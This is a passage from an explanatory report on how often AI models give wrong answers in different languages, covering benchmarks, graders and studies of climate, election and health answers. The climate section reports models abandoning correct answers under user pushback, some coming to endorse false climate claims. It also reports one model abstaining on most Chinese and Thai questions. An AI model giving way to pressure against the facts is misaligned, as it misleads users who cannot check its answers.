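Because the questions are written natively in each language, their difficulty also varies by language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F-score of 71 in Thai and 53 in Japanese, but Chen and colleagues report that the Thai questions were easier on the whole and the Japanese ones harder. The scores therefore do not show that Gemini is a better source for Thai speakers than for Japanese speakers. Comparing different models in the same language is safer.

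| Test | Languages | Source of the questions | Does an abstention count separately from an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | 42 | English exams, translated | No, multiple choice |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Regional exams | No, multiple choice |
| MILU | 11 | Indian cultural and general knowledge | No, multiple choice |
| BHRAM-IL | 5 | Mostly translated from English | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | 9 | Wikipedia in each language | Yes |
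| Chen and colleagues | 11 | Local sources in each language | Yes |

The better kind of test depends on what the user asks. A parallel test suits the zinc question, because the fact is the same everywhere and only the language changes. A native test suits a question about which local office issues a land certificate. A model's score on one kind is a poor guide to its score on the other. Chen and colleagues compared a group of models on SimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA and their own test. A version of Qwen 3.5 Plus came second on the first two and eighth on the third.

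### Correct, wrong and abstained

Most multilingual results are a single accuracy figure, but Chen and colleagues report how often each of 21 models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. The table's last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong answers, a "net score" that Anthropic also uses.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
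|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 17.8 |

All five models have successors, but the pattern matters more than the exact figures. GPT-5.5 almost never abstained and answered more than two in five questions incorrectly. Opus 4.7 gave half as many wrong answers and abstained on well over a third of the questions.

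Chen and colleagues rank the models by F-score, which puts Opus 4.7 seventh, though it would be second by net score. The F-score is twice the correct share divided by one plus the share attempted, so a guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 50% gains from a guess that has a 30% chance of being right, even though such guesses would mislead users seven times in ten.

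A developer who looked only at the overall abstention rate would see a more careful model but miss large differences between languages. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the F-score went from 68 to 69 in French, but fell from 44 to 11 in Chinese and from 51 to 17 in Thai. An F-score of 11 means that Opus 4.7 got at most about 11% of the Chinese questions right, while Opus 4.6 must have got at least 28% right. A model is unlikely to forget that much from one version to the next, and Opus 4.7 abstained more than twice as often overall, so it probably declined most of the Chinese questions. If so, Chinese speakers would have received far fewer wrong answers but also hardly any right ones, while French speakers lost nothing.

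In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a similar test using part of ECLeKTic, a Google dataset with questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The questions were in 12 languages, including Hindi, Hebrew, Indonesian and Korean but no African language. Anthropic asked each question only in the language of its article, with no web search, and graded answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

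The card plots the correct rate and the net score, and a reader can work out the error and abstention rates from these. If a model gets 50% right and has a net score of 20, it got 30% wrong and abstained on the other 20%. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers, had the highest net score of the Claude models in the comparison. A setting that made it reason for longer gave the highest share of correct answers but a slightly lower net score, because it added more errors than correct answers. That setting might still suit someone who can identify and discard the errors, but the health worker has no way to do so.

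The card for Opus 5 reports factual hallucinations only on AA-Omniscience, whose questions are in English. On that test, the model's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. The card's multilingual tests are Global-MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU, none of which count abstentions, so the card doesn't show whether the model admits ignorance as readily in Yoruba as in English.

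### How far to trust the grader

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but marking an answer in the model's own words requires judging whether it means the same as the reference answer. The simplest method is to have a program compare the text of the two answers.

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The questions fall into nine categories, including general facts, facts about India, mathematics and putting jumbled words in order. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of them from English, and bilingual annotators reviewed about 10%. The researchers ran 14 models on 10,265 of the questions. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and many were small.

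The main score requires an exact match on the factual questions. A second score accepts small differences in wording and gives credit for a correct answer in the wrong language. Models answered in the wrong language 16% to 47% of the time, depending on the model and the language of the instructions. The average over all models and categories was 0.23 on the main score and 0.385 on the second. For general facts about medicine and health, the two scores were 0.07 and 0.37.

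The models knew the same amount under both rules, so 0.07 understates what they knew. But the more lenient score has faults too. Comparing strings for similarity can accept a wrong year that differs from the right one by a single digit. And a correct answer in English is of little use to someone who reads only Odia, so it could reasonably be counted as a failure, though not as a false statement. Terdalkar and colleagues call such an answer a "language hallucination", and their definition of a factual hallucination covers any answer in the right language that doesn't match the reference, even "I don't know".

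Most of the recent tests use a language model as the grader. This allows for different spellings and phrasings, but works only if the model is proficient in the language. Chen and colleagues checked their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against human annotators on 600 answers in nine languages, and the two agreed on 98%. Agreement ranged from 95.5% in Malay to 100% in Thai, a difference of three answers out of about 67 per language. Gemini was also one of the models under test, but it graded its own answers about as accurately (98%) as those of GPT-5.4 (98.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (97.5%).

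This is reassuring for those nine languages, which include Spanish, Japanese, Indonesian and Russian, but it is little evidence about Somali or Igbo. Grading is easier than answering, since the grader has the reference answer and often needs only to find the same name or number. But a grader can still make mistakes where languages differ. For example, one that takes *saa kumi na mbili* (six o'clock) to mean twelve o'clock will mark a correct Swahili answer about sunrise as an error.

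Grading errors like this one can make a model seem less accurate in one language than in another when it isn't. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both English and Somali, and the grader makes no mistakes in English. In Somali, the grader rejects 10% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The model's measured score in Somali is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%, seven points below its English score. In general, if *c* is the true share of correct answers, *r* the share of correct answers the grader rejects and *a* the share of wrong answers it accepts, the measured score is *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*.

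A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If the model is right only half the time in Somali and the grader accepts a fifth of the wrong answers because they sound plausible, the measured score is 60%. This mistake is worse for users who cannot check answers, because the grader misses errors that they would miss too. It may also be fairly likely when the grader and the model learned the same errors from similar text, although a reliable reference answer should prevent most of it.

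Speakers of the language can check a grader by marking a sample of the same answers, as Chen and colleagues arranged. A couple of hundred answers per language would be enough to detect a grader as poor as the one in the Somali example. Without such a check, a gap of a few points on an open-ended test in a low-resource language could be due to grading errors.

### How large the language gap is now

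The gap between languages is probably small for the best models on translated exam questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages and 93.0% on MILU across 11. The older or smaller Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0% and 89.3%. These figures are averages, without a score for each language.

An average of 94% limits how bad the low-resource languages can be as a group. Even if Fable 5.1 had scored 100% in the 29 other languages, the 13 that Singh and colleagues class as low-resource would have averaged about 81%. More realistically, averages of 96.7% in the 29 and 88% in the 13 would also give 94.0%, a gap of almost nine points. The score in one language could still be far below the rest. When Singh and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024, all now well out of date, scores varied about twice as much among low-resource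 languages as among high-resource ones, even on questions that did not depend on culture.

With a nine-point gap in accuracy, a speaker of a low-resource language would get nearly four times as many wrong answers. A model is wrong on about 3 questions in 100 at 96.7% accuracy and on 12 in 100 at 88%.

Scores may be a little lower on exams from the countries themselves. A reader's summary on Hacker News of the results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives 90.5% for INCLUDE, which uses such exams. The figure is second-hand, and the summary's number for Global-MMLU is slightly below the one Anthropic later gave for Fable 5.

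Smaller models have much larger gaps between languages. In the tests by Terdalkar and colleagues, Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 0.58 in English and between 0.26 and 0.33 in the four Indian languages. The category most relevant to honesty is questions with no valid answer, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers.) A model passes by calling the question invalid. Models averaged 0.57 on these questions in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages, so they were considerably more likely to accept a false assumption in Hindi or Odia than in English. A service that runs a small model to save money may expose its users to errors that the leading models no longer make.

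The gap on local facts can't be measured with a single number because the questions differ between languages, but error rates are high in all of them. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 30% of Chen and colleagues' questions wrong. Web search raised GPT-5.2's score by only four to five points and didn't improve DeepSeek-V3.2's. They suggest that search engines index local sources poorly and that models sometimes fail to use the search results.

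### Languages without a test

Coverage is worst where users have the fewest alternatives. The native test by Chen and colleagues separates wrong answers from abstentions, but it does not include Arabic, Turkish or any African or South Asian language. Global-MMLU includes nine African languages, among them Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, but its questions focus heavily on the United States and give the model no way to abstain. Global-MMLU has no questions in Kikuyu, Kinyarwanda or Quechua.

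Even MultiQ covers only 137 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, or about 2%. Its questions exist only in languages that Google Translate supported in early 2024, and building a translation system for a language takes a lot of text in that language. The languages without a translated test are therefore mostly those with the least text for models to learn from. Native tests need less technology, but they need written sources that an annotator can cite and a second person can check, and many of these languages have few such sources.

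Nearly all of these tests also use written questions, so even a test in Kikuyu would probably miss the speech-recognition mistakes that affect a farmer who uses a voice service.

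## Errors in full answers on health, climate and elections

The answer to a factual test question is usually a name, a number or a letter, but people who ask an assistant for help usually get a paragraph. An assistant might tell the health worker to give a child over six months 20 milligrams of zinc a day, dissolve the tablet in clean water, continue for five days, keep up breastfeeding, and go to a clinic if there is blood in the stool. Only the five-day duration is wrong. If she already knows that some of the other advice is correct, she has more reason to believe the part that is wrong.

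An answer's error rate depends on what is counted. If an answer makes five claims in forty words, and one wrong word makes one claim false, the error rate is 20% by claim, 2.5% by word and 100% by whole answer. The studies below count either words or whole answers, so a rate of 8% in one study can mean less accurate answers than a rate of 18% in another.

An answer can also do harm by leaving something out. If a reply about a child who is losing fluid omitted oral rehydration solution, which replaces that fluid, the child could still be in danger even if every sentence in the reply were true.

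### False statements and unsupported statements

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are statements that depart from a text the model was given.

If the clinic's training manual is out of date and recommends five days of zinc, an assistant that receives the manual and answers "five days" is faithful to it but wrong. To give the correct answer, "ten to fourteen days", the assistant would have to depart from the manual. A service like ASHABot, which answers from documents that doctors selected, needs both accurate documents and a model that keeps to them.

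Thoresen and Smart measure faithfulness to a source, while the audits of climate, election and health answers measure truth by comparing the answers with scientific knowledge, official rules or medical guidelines. The study covering the most languages falls in between, because it checks answers given from memory against a single Wikipedia article.

### Errors per word in 30 languages

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) trained a language model to find errors in long answers so they could estimate error rates in 30 languages without paying people to read thousands of answers.

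The researchers began with about 30,000 English answers in which a model had planted errors and marked their positions. They machine-translated these answers into the other languages, then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to read a Wikipedia article together with an answer and label each token (a word or piece of a word) as hallucinated or not. A single detector trained on all the languages worked better than a separate detector for each.

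To test the detector, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 300 questions in each language and insert errors on purpose. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors. The detector's F-score here combines the share of flagged tokens that are errors with the share of errors it flags. It was between 70 and 90 against GPT-4's labels and between 59 and 73 against the human labels.

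The annotators also rated how likely each error was to fool a reader. They rated 40.5% of the errors as likely or very likely to do so, and 46.5% as unlikely or very unlikely. They had the Wikipedia article in front of them, and a reader with nothing to compare the answer with would probably miss more errors.

The detector makes mistakes, so its raw count needs correcting. If *H* is the number of tokens it flags, *N* the total number of tokens, *P* its precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are errors) and *R* its recall (the share of errors it flags), the estimated error rate is *PH*/(*RN*). Multiplying by *P* removes the false alarms, and dividing by *R* adds the errors the detector missed. For example, if the detector flags 850 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 75%, the estimate is 9.4%.

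GPT-4 then wrote 51,133 questions about articles from each language's own Wikipedia, and 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered them. Each model's rate, averaged across languages, was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%. Across all 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of web text in a language or the size of its Wikipedia.

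This result is surprising because tests with short questions usually find more errors in low-resource languages. The models wrote longer answers in the languages they knew better, which may partly explain the result. Those answers contained more wrong tokens in total, but not more per hundred tokens. A short reply in Sindhi may have few errors because it contains little information, and the study, by design, did not measure how much of the question an answer covered.

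The questions also differ between languages. To get reliable reference texts, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles with at least 2,000 characters and a history of collaborative editing. In a small edition such as Sindhi, the articles that meet these criteria may be mostly about well-known subjects, which would make the Sindhi questions easier than the Hebrew ones.

The correction formula is another source of doubt because it assumes that the detector is as precise on real answers as on the practice answers GPT-4 filled with errors. If a quarter of the tokens in the practice answers are wrong, a detector that flags 75% of wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones has a precision of 83% on them. If only 5% of the tokens in real answers are wrong, the same detector will flag 375 wrong tokens and 475 correct ones out of 10,000. From those 850 flags, the formula gives an error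 rate of 9.4% instead of 5%. The size of this distortion depends on the detector's false alarm rate, which could easily differ between Sindhi and Hebrew.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend the formula by showing that estimates based on human labels and on GPT-4's labels agree fairly well in the five languages that have both (a correlation of 0.83). But both sets of labels are for the same error-filled answers, so the comparison can't reveal this problem. Some of the flagged tokens also aren't false statements, since about a third of the passages the human annotators marked were unverifiable or subjective rather than contradicted by the article.

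The study is therefore weak evidence that low-resource languages are as safe as others. It is better evidence that an error rate per word can hide what a user cares about, because the health worker acts on one detail of the reply, the number of days.

In the same study, smaller models had significantly higher error rates overall. Models that officially supported more languages also had higher rates, but with only six model families, this could have other causes. All 11 models tested are far weaker than today's leading assistants.

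### Keeping to a supplied text

Thoresen and Smart found more errors in languages with fewer resources. They gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in it. To train a detector for each language, they had GPT-5-mini write plausible false answers, most with subtle changes to a fact, a date or a number. The table shows the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token as unsupported.

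| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, can run on a phone, which makes it attractive where there is no signal. It was nearly as good as the others in English, but it added unsupported information to more than half of its answers in Danish and Icelandic. A developer who tested it only in English would have little warning of this problem.

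Counting answers rather than words doesn't explain why these results differ from those for 30 languages, because Thoresen and Smart also calculated rates per token, which were 1% to 3% in English and 15% to 36% in Icelandic. The choice of languages may matter more, since error rates can easily track language resources across four languages even if they don't across 30. The tasks also differ, because a model that is given the answer needs to read the language well but doesn't need to remember the fact.

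Some of the Icelandic errors are probably false alarms. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detectors may overestimate hallucination, particularly in lower-resource languages. They report about 90% accuracy for the Danish and German detectors but give no figure for Icelandic. If the Icelandic detector wrongly flagged one correct answer in ten, Cogito-Qwen's true rate would be about 9% rather than 18%. Models also split words from less common languages into more pieces, so the detector has more chances to flag something in an Icelandic sentence. Both effects exaggerate the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

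### Spotting errors in someone else's text

A user with nobody to ask could paste an answer into another assistant and ask whether it is right. This check depends on the assistant's ability to find factual errors, which Ralethe and Buys (2026) tested in *Multi-Hall-SA*. They took government texts in English and four South African languages (isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho) and created versions with a wrong date, name, number or place. The errors correspond across languages, so the scores are directly comparable. Four leading models found up to 23.6% fewer of the errors in the South African languages than in English. With the largest drop, a model that found 80 errors in English would find about 61.

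Supplying the models with relevant knowledge reduced the gap by 59.4% on average, which suggests that much of the problem was missing information rather than an inability to read the languages. The result is discouraging for users with no other source, because the check works best when somebody can provide the facts they lack.

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. They planted one error in each answer or summary and asked models to identify its type. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi. Human annotators also agreed least in Hindi, and the program that planted the errors produced more ungrammatical text in Hindi and Turkish, which the researchers removed. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from the test material.

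Neither study measures how often assistants make such errors themselves. But both are a reason to be careful with any study that uses a language model to find errors, including those on 30 languages and on Icelandic, because a model that misses errors makes assistants look more accurate than they are.

### Climate answers in 13 languages

UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models, but only five of them in 13 languages, according to *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026).

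Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report, says the models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English, with similar results in Spanish, French and Portuguese. Accuracy was 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A Swahili speaker would therefore get nearly twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker (21.7% against 11.4%). All four of the weaker languages have tens of millions of speakers, and there is no reason to expect higher accuracy in languages with fewer speakers.

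The type of question affected accuracy far more than the language did. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% when they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The researchers also asked 656 questions about climate policy and checked the answers against a simulation called En-ROADS, according to *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026). When asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. An assistant that explains climate science well may therefore do no better than chance on how policies combine, even in English.

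In another experiment, the researchers argued with 15 models that had answered correctly. They started with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts and finally invented evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models came to endorse the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement.

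Questioning the assistant is one of the few checks available to someone with no other source. These results suggest that it is a poor one, because a model may give way even when its first answer was right. The ASHA who believed that iron tablets should be taken at night asked her nurse, who told her that the bot was right. If she had argued with one of these models instead, it might have agreed with her. The experiment challenged only correct answers, so it does not show how often an objection leads a model to correct a mistake.

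### Election answers in English and Spanish

Unlike the facts of climate science, voting rules are local and change often. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue report *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on the voting rules of ten US states in June 2026. They asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones about each state, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses.

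For each ordinary question, the researchers first wrote a full answer from official sources, covering the basic fact and the deadlines, exceptions and steps that a voter would need. A language model flagged possible problems in each response, and seven analysts then sorted the responses by hand.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Right at its core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
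| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Omissions therefore account for about ten points of the 16-point gap between the languages. An answer counted as incomplete only if a voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the difference. Omissions are particularly hard for users to detect because nothing in the answer looks odd.

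Some errors occurred in both languages. A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania can't reject a postal ballot solely because the date on its envelope is wrong or missing. Each of the six chatbots told voters in at least one language that such a ballot could be rejected.

The answers also varied with how directly the question addressed the rule. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature. When it was about postal voting more generally, only 9 of 36 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature alternative. A factual test would probably ask the direct question and credit the model with knowing the rule, but a voter who has never heard of the four digits can't ask about them.

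The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and 82% of the Spanish ones, so it did better in Spanish than four of the other five chatbots did in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% in English to 40% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. These figures are approximate, because the researchers asked each question only once and chose states whose rules were complicated or had recently changed. They also reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have.

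On the leading questions, which assumed false or misleading claims about fraud and voting machines, the chatbots rejected the claims almost as often in Spanish (89% of the time) as in English (91%). They did much better than the models tested on climate did under pressure, but each leading question was a single message, whereas the climate researchers kept arguing. Journalists have also published many fact-checks of these claims, and the chatbots did worse on vaguer concerns that are harder to refute.

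In that part of the test, one in six Spanish responses also had no links to sources, compared with about 3% of English responses. A link to an official page is the easiest way for a voter to check an answer, so Spanish speakers had less help doing so, even though they had more to check.

Chatbots probably made more errors in 2024, when a group including the newsroom Proof News tested them in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports errors in 48% of the 250 responses overall. The questions and grading differed from those in the later test, so the fall in errors since 2024 can't be measured exactly.

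### Health answers across languages

*Better to Ask in English*, an early study of health answers by Jin and colleagues, tested language models in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish and found that the English answers were best. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which reports that result, found that almost all the chatbots it tested also scored higher in English than in German on adjusting drug doses for older patients with weak kidneys. German has a great deal of medical text, so a shortage of it can't explain the gap.

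More recent comparisons give less uniform results. *HealMed* (2026) has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, including multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and two experts reviewed every translation. Scores fell most in low-resource languages. The strongest commercial models were the most stable, while models with special medical training were often less stable. A medical model may therefore be the wrong choice for a clinic that works in a low-resource language. The experts' corrections raised some scores and lowered others, so bad translation does not always lower a model's score.

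*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* examines chatbot advice on how people with diabetes should adjust their medicines while fasting, where a wrong answer can put someone in hospital. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered 46 questions in both English and Arabic, giving 138 answers in each language. Similar shares fully agreed with international guidelines (76.8% in English and 77.5% in Arabic), but 19 Arabic answers contained harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines, compared with 11 English ones.

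The increase came from Gemini, which went from two such answers in English to eight in Arabic, and Copilot, which went from two to six. ChatGPT went from seven to five. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the study found no statistically significant effect of language on accuracy, completeness or safety. But the worst answers can become more common even when the average stays the same, and they matter most to a patient who cannot recognise them.

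*Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found that chatbots' answers about dental emergencies were slightly more accurate in English than in Arabic or Chinese. The difference was statistically significant.

English scored lowest in one comparison. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) used 30 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's published set of health conversations with grading criteria, in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.68 in Swahili. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51, 0.61 and 0.66. However, a language model graded the English answers, while a different pair of human experts graded the answers in each of the other languages. The simplest explanation for the low English scores is that the model graded more strictly. Differences between the experts may also explain why Gemini scored lower in French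 (0.52) than in Swahili. The paper interprets the spread as a sign that gaps between languages persist in open-ended answers, but these scores can't support that conclusion or its opposite.

Comparisons of this kind usually assume that a good answer in one language is good in every language, but *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) argues that researchers have not shown this. Some multilingual tests, for example, treat Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language without asking doctors elsewhere. The assumption is reasonable for questions about zinc, but not for questions about which malaria medicine to take or which emergency number to call, because those answers depend on the country.

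Even a weaker answer may be better than what the user could otherwise find. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* compared five chatbots with ordinary websites in English and Romanian. The Romanian websites left out more than the English ones. The chatbots were about as accurate as the websites when asked one broad question, and more accurate when asked about each topic separately, particularly in Romanian. The researchers urge caution in comparing such different sources. But if the result holds, a Romanian parent who switched from the chatbot to a web search would often have found worse information.

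### How large the gaps are

The size of a gap depends heavily on what researchers count as a failure. The table gives the share of answers that failed under different definitions.

| Study | What counts as a failure | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Wrong answer | 11.4% | Hindi and Bengali 16.4%, Swahili 21.7% |
| Elections | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | Spanish 18% |
| Elections | Anything less than accurate and complete | 29% | Spanish 45% |
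| Diabetes and fasting | Harmful or contrary to guidelines | 8.0% | Arabic 13.8% |
| Diabetes and fasting | Anything less than full agreement with guidelines | 23.2% | Arabic 22.5% |

A stricter definition widens the gap for election answers from 6 to 16 points and removes the gap for diabetes answers. Spanish speakers mostly got incomplete answers, while Arabic speakers got fewer answers that were partly correct and more that were dangerous. Neither definition is wrong, but a headline based on only one would be misleading.

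The definition also helps explain why Spanish answers were about as good as English ones on climate but clearly worse on elections. An answer that must list every deadline and exception is much harder to get right than one about the greenhouse effect. The subject probably matters too, because climate science is the same everywhere and has been covered at length in Spanish, while little has been written in Spanish about postal ballots in Minnesota. Minnesota had the widest gap between the two languages in the election test, 77% against 50%.

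The three subjects look more alike when only outright errors are counted. Speakers of the other languages in the table got roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as many wrong or harmful answers as English speakers. This similarity may be partly luck, since the studies used different models and the diabetes figures are uncertain. It also covers only languages with many speakers and, for Spanish and Arabic, a lot of text. At the climate error rates, a Swahili speaker who noticed one error in ten would act on about 20 wrong answers in every 100, while an English speaker who noticed half would act on about six.

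## Why a model can know a fact in one language and miss it in another

Some of the extra errors in Swahili or Hindi are about facts the model can state correctly in English. The health worker's assistant might answer "five days" in Swahili and "ten to fourteen days" in English. In that case it has learned the right number but fails to produce it in her language.

To answer her, the assistant has to understand the question, recall how long the treatment lasts and express the answer in Swahili. It might misread the question as asking how many tablets to give each day. It might have learned the duration from English text and fail to recall it when the question is in Swahili. Or it might recall the right number but write *nne* (four) instead of *kumi na nne* (fourteen).

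### Understanding the question

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they reply. This reasoning is usually in English, even when the question is in another language. The study tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school-level maths problems in ten languages. These problems require little factual knowledge, so most errors come from misreading the problem, faulty reasoning or a badly written reply. In one Swahili problem about oranges, the model called the wording confusing and ignored the one bad orange.

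The model solved 96.5% of the problems in English and 29.3% in Swahili. Starting its reasoning with a correct English translation of the problem raised its Swahili score to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the English reasoning instead of the Swahili reply raised the score only from 29.3% to 31.7%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from reading the question, not from writing the answer. In German, which the model reads well, the translation added less than two points.

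Qwen3-4B is much weaker than today's leading assistants, so the result matters most for services that run small models to save money. The zinc question is also short and harder to misread than a maths problem with several conditions.

### Recalling a fact learned in another language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can transfer facts from one language to another. One example is the question of who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the Wikipedias of the other 11 languages in the test. Anthropic asked ECLeKTic questions only in the language of each question's source article, so its results don't measure this transfer.

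For each of the 12 languages, the researchers sampled 100 articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Gemini wrote questions from the articles' opening sentences, and human annotators discarded questions that were unclear or not specific to the language. Translating the remaining 384 questions into every language produced 4,608 test items. The method assumes that a fact from an article that exists in only one language is also rare in the other languages' training text. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can verify this, but a second set of questions, from more popular articles, gave similar results.

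The test's overall success score is the share of items that a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the item's language. Its transfer score is the share of items answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in the item's language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first by the second shows that it answered about 64% of items correctly in the article's language. Out of 100 items, it therefore got about 36 wrong in the article's language, and about 22 right in that language but wrong in the item's language.

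The researchers then gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, increasing amounts of help.

| Help given with the question | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the article's language | 41.4% |
| The title of the article, in its own language | 47.4% |
| The passage containing the answer, in its own language | 94.3% |

When the model was given the passage, it still had to understand a question in one language, find the answer in another and express it in the first. It nearly always succeeded, so most of its failures without the passage must have been failures of recall. The title helped with about one item in eight, but it can give the answer away, as "Tobias Meister" would for the Brad Pitt question. The name of the language is less likely to give the answer away, and it still helped with about one item in fourteen.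 This suggests that the model had stored some facts it could not recall without a cue.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, looked for the same problem inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They asked it simple factual questions in six languages, such as what the main religion of Thailand is. They used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what word the model would produce if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. When the model answered correctly in a language other than English, the English answer usually appeared in the middle layers, and the word in the language of the question replaced it only near the end. In 78.3% of the errors, the correct English answer was never the top prediction at any layer. In the other 21.7% it was, but the model failed to translate it into the language of the question.

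In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) trained models on English questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, so no model could have seen the facts before. They then tested the models in several languages. The models did best in English, and Chua and colleagues call this gap a "crosslingual knowledge barrier". But the models had also scored best in English before this training, so failed recall doesn't explain the whole gap.

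In another of their tests, GPT-4's score on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 68.6% when the question and its options were in a random mix of five European languages. Part of that drop comes from the odd format, because models tended to avoid an option in a different language from the rest, even when it was right.

### Expressing the answer

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, also used the logit lens, but on a task with almost no facts to recall. They asked two models with 8 billion parameters to translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They counted a wrong final word as a translation failure, the "translation barrier" of the title, if the right meaning had appeared in any other language at an earlier layer.

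These translation failures made up more than half of the errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and in 78% for Llama 3.1. From Spanish into Marathi, they made up 91% of Llama's errors. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a match counted in any of dozens of languages and at any of several layers, and some matches can happen by accident. In a check on four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the right final word more often, but translation failures still accounted for a large share of its errors.

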